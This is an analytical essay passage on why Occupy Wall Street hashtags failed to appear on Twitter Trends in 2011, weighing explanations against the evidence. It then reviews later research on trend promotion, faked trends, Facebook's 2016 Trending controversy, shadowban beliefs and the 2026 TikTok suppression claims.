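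Lotan gave two further reasons. Occupy had to compete with #ThankYouSteve, a tribute to Steve Jobs, and #KimKWedding, about the wedding of the television personality Kim Kardashian. Its supporters also divided their tweets among several hashtags, which lowered the count for each. The tribute to Jobs can explain only part of Occupy's absence from Trends, because he died on 5 October, after the two days that caused most of the complaints. Dividing tweets among hashtags could have mattered throughout, though Lotan's city lists suggest that the main hashtag could still trend.

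Steve Jobs's death also provided an unusually clean comparison, because nobody accused Twitter of wanting to suppress the news. Two hours after the news, "Steve Jobs" was in 15.85 per cent of all tweets but was not trending, as Johnston noted on Student Activism (2011). "RIP STEVE JOBS" led the worldwide list with a fifth of that traffic, and "Apple II" made the list with 0.02 per cent of tweets. #OccupyWallStreet had about a sixtieth of the traffic of Jobs's name. A reader who had set the Trends list to Japan reported that "Steve Jobs" had been trending there since the announcement. Johnston suggested that the name was less common in Japanese tweets and so counted as new. The preference for novelty explains both why the name was not trending and why Japan was an exception.

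Baseline traffic explains the next case less well. Early on 11 October, police arrested about a hundred Occupy Boston demonstrators. Johnston reported on Student Activism (2011) that the phrase "Occupy Boston" then trended worldwide, but #OccupyBoston did not, even though it had three times the traffic. The two had risen almost in step the day before, until the hashtag shot ahead after midnight. The hashtag had been only slightly busier on earlier days, so a test based on the baseline alone should have favoured it. Johnston's explanation, which he called "an educated guess", was that a committed group was tweeting and retweeting the hashtag in a concerted effort, while journalists, Boston residents and curious onlookers used the plain phrase. What Elman had said about diversity gives this some support, but Johnston did not count the users of either term.

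In his post on Jobs, Johnston also advised anyone whose cause was missing from Trends to check whether related phrases were trending. For Occupy, he suggested "Zuccotti Square" and "NYPD". Almost six weeks later, when police cleared the park, the protest terms that trended were related phrases like these. According to Nieman Lab, they included "Broadway and Pine", a nearby street corner. Because Johnston had named this kind of term beforehand, this is better evidence than an explanation fitted to the facts afterwards. A misspelling of the park's name also trended, as "Lenon" had before.

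### Evidence against Twitter's explanation

The most direct challenge came from Jonathan Albright, whom the news site Eurasia Review described as a doctoral researcher at the University of Auckland. In The Conversation, he used Trendistic to compare #occupywallstreet on 1 October with two hashtags that trended for most of that day, #october and #whatyoushouldknowaboutme. He found that #october was older and had a higher baseline, so it should have done worse than #occupywallstreet on novelty. #occupywallstreet had also risen more steeply than #whatyoushouldknowaboutme, so it should have done better on speed. He doubted that divided hashtags could explain the difference, but he did not allege a conspiracy, and he wrote that his comparison was not a complete statistical analysis.

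The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because a word that people have used for years can still surge on a particular day, as #october would be expected to on 1 October. The second depends on how one measures a rise. Albright used the difference between the baseline and the peak, as a share of all tweets. In an invented example, a protest hashtag that goes from 0.05 to 0.30 per cent gains 0.25 percentage points, and a joke that goes from 0.001 to 0.20 per cent gains 0.199. The protest rose more by that measure, but it grew sixfold while the joke grew two hundredfold, so software that compares each term with its own past would probably rank the joke higher. Albright's finding is strong evidence against the idea that Trends measured the absolute rise in volume, but Twitter had not said that it did.

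*The Digital Evolution of Occupy Wall Street* (Conover, Ferrara and colleagues, 2013) also casts some doubt on the idea that Occupy grew too steadily to trend. In a sample of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of all public tweets, it found large bursts of Occupy tweets around protests and police action, including the first arrests and the November eviction. Lotan could still be right, because the study combined tweets from all places and counted #ows together with every hashtag beginning with #occupy, while Twitter scored each term separately in each city. The data can't settle Albright's case either, because the collection system failed from 29 September to 4 October and missed the day of the Brooklyn Bridge arrests.

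The study by Conover and colleagues offers some indirect support for the cluster explanation. They picked 25,000 users at random from those who had tweeted about Occupy. Before the protests began, nearly 30 per cent of these users' retweets and almost a quarter of their mentions involved other people who would later tweet about Occupy. The researchers concluded that the movement had drawn in "an already tightly interconnected community" instead of bringing separate groups together. A rule that rewarded spread across clusters would have counted against a hashtag used by such a community. But the researchers did not study Trends, and they did not run the same calculation for the users of a hashtag that trended. Fans of a singer or a television show might be just as closely connected.

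### Why the counts could not settle the matter

All these analysts had partial data. Trendistic gave each term's share of traffic but not the number of people tweeting it, Gaffney had data for only one day, and nobody outside Twitter had the scores its software gave each term. More tweets could not have settled why the hashtag was missing from Trends, because several explanations would account for its absence. The table compares three of them with the main observations.

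| Observation | The baseline was too high | Too few kinds of people used it | Twitter blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| #occupywallstreet never made New York's list | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| It did make the lists in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco | Expected | Unclear | Only if the block was local |
| "Occupy Boston" trended, but the busier #OccupyBoston did not | Hard to explain | Expected | Possible, but it would have hidden little |
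| "The NYPD" trended during the eviction, but #ows did not | Expected | Expected | Possible, but it would have hidden little |
| "Steve Jobs" did not trend on the night he died | Expected | Hard to explain | No plausible motive |

The protesters complained about the first observation, but it fits every explanation equally well. The other observations suggest that a block is a poor explanation and that the baseline and the spread of users both mattered.

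It is very hard to tell how much each factor mattered, because the weights are unknown. Suppose that the software scores a term by adding its surge to *k* times its spread across users. In an invented version of the Boston case, the hashtag has a surge of 30 and a spread of 0.4, and the phrase has a surge of 10 and a spread of 0.8. The phrase scores higher if 10 + 0.8*k* is greater than 30 + 0.4*k*, which is true when *k* is greater than 50. Nobody outside Twitter knew *k*, and nobody had measured the spread. Johnston could therefore explain the result by assuming a large enough *k*, and nobody could have proved him wrong by counting tweets.

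In the comments on Johnston's third post, a reader named Ben Borges asked Twitter to publish the top 100 trends instead of ten. This would have helped a great deal, because outsiders could have seen whether a busy hashtag had just missed the top ten, perhaps in fourteenth place, or was missing from all hundred, which would have been much more suspicious. Elman called the suggestion a "good idea" and said Twitter would explore it.

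### What outsiders can check today

Twitter, which became X in 2023, now describes the process in more detail than Elman did. According to X's help page *Trends Recommendations*, the software splits posts into phrases and removes curse words, very common words and posts from low-trust accounts, such as new ones with few followers. It counts each phrase over several lengths of time and turns the counts into a score for how "trendy" the phrase is. For personalised lists, it combines this score with a measure of how well the subject matches the user's interests, giving the match 50 per cent more weight than the score. Machine-learning models then put the results in the order predicted to attract the most engagement. Users can also open a tab of unpersonalised trends for a place.

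X writes that the detection stage uses only the text of posts and facts about their authors, such as the age of the account, their interests and their location. If that list is complete, this stage does not check who follows whom or apply the cluster test that Gillespie described. According to X's *Our approach to recommendations*, X also groups related hashtags, so #ows and #occupywallstreet might now count as one subject. According to the same page, X tries not to recommend material that it knows came from a hack, unless it comes from a website that reports or comments on the material, which could be a new reason for a subject's absence from Trends. Neither page gives the formula for the trend score, the lengths of time or the threshold for making the list, so an outsider still could not calculate whether a particular hashtag should have trended.

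X has published a good deal of code for a feature other than Trends, the For You timeline of recommended posts. Sol Messing looked at the first release in 2023 and, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, called it a "highly redacted, incomplete" part of the system. In August 2026 X released far more, including the weights that the feed gives to different signals and the filters that remove posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quoted TechCrunch's report that the code was now 10 to 15 times larger, and that users could download a record of any labels X had put on their account or posts. Such a record would have interested activists who suspected that Twitter was hiding their tweets, but the announcement concerned the For You feed and did not mention how trends are detected. Several Slashdot readers also pointed out that nobody outside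 X can confirm that it runs the code it publishes.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must include the most significant criteria and the relative importance of the parameters (Verfassungsblog, 2023). X describes Trends as a recommendation system. A platform can meet this duty with a general description and does not have to publish its code or exact thresholds. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their systems, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. That access could be more useful than a published formula if it included the terms that narrowly missed the Trends list.

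X has been slow to comply with the Act. In January 2025 the European Commission added three technical measures on X's recommender system to its existing investigation, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under digital services act* (2025). In late 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that X has since offered to correct, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan on transparency and researchers' access in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. X therefore has until about mid-January 2027.

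## Later studies of what trending does and what people believe about it

Gillespie made two claims that tweet counts could not test, and he offered no data for either. The first was that appearing on the Trends list brings a term more attention, which he doubted in 2011 but made part of a feedback loop he described in 2012. The second was that people trust automated lists to be neutral. Researchers have since measured the first fairly directly, but the evidence on the second is more scattered and comes largely from disputes about other platforms.

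### How much attention a place on the list brings

Terms trend because people are already interested in them, which makes the effect of trending hard to measure. If tweets about a football final increase after it appears on the trending list, the match may be the reason. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues got around this problem by studying hashtags that organised groups had pushed onto the list, with no major outside event behind them. They used 418 hashtags from Turkey in July 2019, many of which were political slogans or illicit advertisements. Another 75 came from that year's Indian election, and volunteers for the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had tweeted them at agreed times.

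The researchers first removed the tweets that belonged to the campaigns. They then checked whether the author of each remaining tweet followed anyone who had already used the hashtag. If so, they assumed that the author had picked it up from that person, and if not, from the Trends list. Finally, they counted tweets in five-minute intervals and looked for a jump when the hashtag began to trend. Their model was, in outline:

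log E(*Y*) = *α* + *λD* + *τt* + *γ*(*D* × *t*) + *βE*

*Y* is the number of tweets in an interval, *D* is 1 if the hashtag is trending and 0 if it is not, *t* is time, and *E* counts the tweets by people who had already seen the hashtag through their networks. The model also has a separate constant for each hashtag. The jump is *λ*. Because the model uses logarithms, a jump of *λ* multiplies the number of tweets by *e*^*λ*. For Turkey *λ* was 0.823, which multiplies tweets by 2.28, an increase of 128 per cent. For India it was 0.506, an increase of 66 per cent.

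These percentages represent only about one extra tweet a minute, because hardly anyone outside the campaigns was using the hashtags beforehand. The increase faded quickly. Moving up from the top 50 to the top ten added about 4 per cent, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. The Indian result is less certain than the Turkish one, because the researchers knew only roughly when each hashtag had started to trend. When they left out the uncertain hour, the estimate barely changed, but it was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

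Several of the researchers' assumptions probably make the effect look too small. Once an official BJP account with 17.4 million followers used a hashtag, they treated all of those followers as having seen it there, even those who later found it on the Trends list. They also counted only tweets, so they missed people who read about a subject because it was trending but did not tweet about it. The effect could also look too large, since some users may have found a hashtag through Twitter's recommended posts. One of the researchers, Dean Eckles, consulted for Twitter while they were revising the paper.

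The people who responded to the trending list were less active and had fewer followers than those who had seen the hashtag through their networks. But a larger share of their followers were new to the hashtag, about 40 per cent in India compared with 20 per cent for the other group. Occupy's supporters hoped to reach this kind of new audience.

Gillespie's feedback loop therefore exists, but for these hashtags it was weak. An extra tweet a minute would have made little difference to #occupywallstreet, which people were already using heavily. The boost varied widely between hashtags, and it might have been larger for a protest in the news than for a gambling advertisement. The researchers did not measure whether journalists pay more attention to a subject once it trends, which may have mattered more to the protesters than additional tweets.

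### Whose activity makes a trend

The Turkish hashtags came from *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), a study of faked trends by Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues. They estimated that fakes made up at least 47 per cent of the daily top five trends in Turkey and at least 20 per cent of the top ten worldwide, and they identified more than 19,000 fake trends, the earliest from June 2015. These figures are weak evidence about the American list in 2011, and Schlessinger and colleagues wrote that faked trends were rare, if they occurred at all, in the United States.

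On these figures, someone who looked at the top five trends in Turkey would on average have seen at least two manufactured ones. Real users later took up some of these. Only the fake accounts used a hashtag advertising a café, but popular users adopted a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul mayoral election. A slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out!" also started as a fake and then set off a genuine controversy. In such cases the list was at first wrong about what people were discussing, but once people took up the topic, an outsider who counted tweets would have found plenty of real ones.

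A trends list can give a skewed picture of the public even when nobody has manipulated it. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) studied American trends from July to September 2016. They compared each hashtag's "promoters", the people who tweeted it before it trended, with American Twitter users as a whole. They used face-recognition software to estimate gender, race and age from profile pictures, and had enough data for 1,430 hashtags. The promoters differed significantly from American Twitter users in gender for 61 per cent of the hashtags, in age for 77 per cent and in race for 80 per cent. Women, Black and Asian users, teenagers and people aged 40 to 64 were often under-represented among the promoters, and middle-aged Black women were the most under-represented.

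The software made many mistakes. It agreed with human judges on gender for 88 per cent of a sample of pictures, on race for 79 per cent and on exact age group for 68 per cent. The researchers also did not look at hashtags that failed to trend, so they could not tell whether Twitter's software favoured some groups' subjects or whether those groups simply tweeted more. Their results therefore only partly support Gillespie's remark that subjects important to Black users seldom trended.

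Once a hashtag was trending, the people who used it were more like Twitter's users as a whole. This fits the Indian finding that the trending list reaches people outside a campaign's own circle, although a subject that is becoming popular may reach a wider public without being on it.

Twitter's users were not representative of Americans. People aged 40 to 64 made up 9 per cent of the Twitter users in the study but 33 per cent of the population. The users who made a subject trend were not representative of Twitter's users either, so a journalist who reported a trend as what the country was talking about would have been wrong.

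### The people behind Facebook's Trending list

Events in 2016 tested the second claim, about faith in automation, much better than Occupy had. Facebook had introduced its own Trending list in 2014. In the spring of 2016, the technology site Gizmodo revealed that a team of contractors chose the topics from those Facebook's software had detected, and wrote the descriptions. Gizmodo then quoted an unnamed former worker who said that the team "routinely suppressed news stories of interest to conservative readers", as Reuters reported in Fortune's *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016). The workers also allegedly added stories that were not trending. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation. In the committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*, he said it would be an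 abuse of trust for a "neutral and inclusive" platform to manipulate political discussion.

Facebook conducted its own investigation into the alleged political bias and denied most of the charge. In *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, its general counsel, Stretch (2016), wrote that the company had found no evidence of systematic political bias and that reviewers had approved liberal and conservative topics at "virtually identical rates", though he could not rule out isolated cases. The similar approval rates are reassuring, but they do not show that the pool of topics was balanced. Facebook had used lists of news outlets to find topics and judge their importance, which Stretch said it would stop doing. Before July 2015, its guidance may also have delayed or excluded topics that major news organisations had not covered, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's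 *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*. A story that circulated mainly on small conservative sites could therefore have been delayed or excluded even if every reviewer was impartial.

Gillespie replied to the controversy in two posts on the Social Media Collective blog. In the first, *Facebook Trending*, he argued that software can detect a surge, but people have to decide what it is about. For example, they must decide whether posts about "Beyonce", "Queen B" and her album *Lemonade* are all on one topic, and whether an election primary is a topic of its own or part of a larger one. He thought the real shock for the public was that there were "people in the algorithm at all". In the second, he listed two dozen decisions that people had to make to produce a set of trending topics, from the length of the baseline to whether to include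 stories about Facebook itself.

Gillespie blamed the way Facebook had organised the work, and did not conclude that the list was bound to be biased. Facebook had hired hourly contractors, set them quotas, and given them detailed rules about capital letters and headlines but little help with political judgements. Newspapers also depend on human judgement, but they have professional standards and competitors who are glad to point out their mistakes. He thought removing the people would not solve Facebook's problem.

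The anger at Facebook is better evidence of faith in automation than the Occupy complaints were. A protester could accuse Twitter of censorship without trusting its list. Facebook's critics objected to people choosing the topics, though newspaper readers take it for granted that editors choose the stories. Thune worried that Facebook could mislead users by describing its algorithm as objective, and he complained that the company had relied on human judgement more than it had acknowledged. His concern makes most sense if users would have expected an automated list to be more impartial than one chosen by people.

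Even so, Gillespie probably overstated how much the public was shocked that people worked on Facebook's list at all. Gizmodo's first article had already revealed that the team existed, but the Senate inquiry followed the second, which alleged political bias. Some critics also pointed out that Facebook's executives were liberals, which is a complaint about particular people. Others may have resented being misled about how Facebook made the list.

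Facebook responded by automating more of its trending list. In August 2016 it announced in *Search FYI* that staff would no longer write descriptions and would make "fewer individual decisions about topics". It had always wanted to automate the list to offer it in more countries, but said it was acting sooner because of feedback that year. A few people stayed on to check that topics matched real news events, so that #lunch, for example, would not trend every day at noon. Nonprofit Quarterly described how the list soon carried a false report that the news anchor Megyn Kelly had been fired for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook dropped the feature in 2018.

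### What makes users suspect hidden suppression

Trusting a company is different from believing that an algorithm can be neutral. A user may think that every list reflects somebody's choices and still trust Twitter to choose reasonably. Survey researchers would have to ask about the two attitudes separately to find out how common each is.

Most of the research on suspicious users has instead asked what led them to think that a platform was hiding their posts. Users often call this a shadowban, which means making someone's posts less visible without telling them. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), a representative American survey found that users most often diagnosed their own shadowban by noticing a drop in engagement, which 44 per cent had done. Another 42 per cent had checked from a second account whether their posts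 were visible. Interview studies reviewed in the same paper found that users treated differences in view counts between similar posts as definitive proof of a shadowban.

Reddit is one of the few sites where researchers can check such suspicions, because it has a forum where a program tells users whether they are shadowbanned. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) examined 94,173 requests that 52,539 users made to this forum over a decade. In 96.6 per cent of the requests, the user was not shadowbanned.

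That figure overstates how often users were mistaken. Some may have asked out of curiosity, and Reddit also hides individual posts, so a user who wasn't shadowbanned could still have been right that something had disappeared. Users also had some reason for suspicion, since Reddit uses shadowbans extensively.

The researchers also surveyed 500 users who had gone to the forum in 2021. The most common reason for going there, given by 16 per cent, was that their posts had received less engagement than they expected. Another 10.6 per cent had noticed that a post was gone, and 5.5 per cent thought they had written something controversial or antagonistic. Only 2.2 per cent said they believed moderators were too ready to impose shadowbans.

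These answers fit part of Gillespie's account, because many people expected a certain amount of attention and suspected interference when they didn't get it. But that expectation may come only from how previous posts did, without any faith in a neutral algorithm. The low figure for heavy-handed moderators also does not show that users trusted Reddit, since people who gave a missing post as their reason may have distrusted the site all along.

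### TikTok in January 2026

On 22 January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump, took control of TikTok's American business. Within days, users complained that TikTok was hiding videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Some videos showed no views. The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed criticism of Trump but gave no details, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre.

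Reason (2026) noted that posts by the National Football League and by someone talking about being ill had also reportedly shown zero views. Eight academics, including Sol Messing, who had earlier examined Twitter's published code, then compared political videos with videos about recipes and the Oscars. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), they reported that posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered. An outage explains this much better than political censorship does. The recipe videos were a useful comparison, as Steve Jobs's name had been in 2011, because nobody had a political reason to hide them.

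The researchers could not rule out smaller-scale suppression. A few hidden posts would not have shown up in their totals, and they had no access to private messages. NPR found in tests that some users could not send the word "Epstein" in these messages, while others could. TikTok had not established the cause when OPB published *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages* (2026).

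Ibrahim and Girmay later looked for a lasting political bias. In April 2026 they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour, including accounts for and against Trump. They found no difference in reach between the two sides when they used a single figure for each account. When they instead treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, one side seemed to reach far fewer people, with odds against chance of more than 10^140 to 1. But readings of the same video an hour apart are almost identical, so treating them as separate counts nearly the same evidence repeatedly. To test the hourly method, they assigned the accounts to sides at random, which ruled out any real political effect, and still found a significant difference 95 per cent of the time.

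By the better method, a randomly chosen pro-Trump account has more views per follower than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54 per cent of the time. With so few accounts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 75 per cent. A very large bias against Trump's critics is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The accounts also differed in size and in the age of their videos, and such differences are a reason to distrust a creator's comparison of two view counts as well.

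The complaints in January were mostly about the new owners. TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm since the takeover, but many users were already worried that Ellison would remake the app to suit Trump. App deletions rose by 130 per cent from the previous month, according to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), but the average number of daily users grew by 2 per cent.

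The academics warned that false accusations can do harm, because a company that will be accused of favouring the government whatever it does has less to lose by actually favouring it. They wanted TikTok to let outside researchers study its recommendations. One of them, Benjamin Guinaudeau, said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that TikTok could currently say almost anything about changes to its algorithm and "we can't verify it". Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that TikTok also hire well-respected liberals to show that it was not biased in Trump's favour. He thought that users would want to know who was in charge, whereas Facebook had tried to win back trust in 2016 by reducing human involvement in its trending list.
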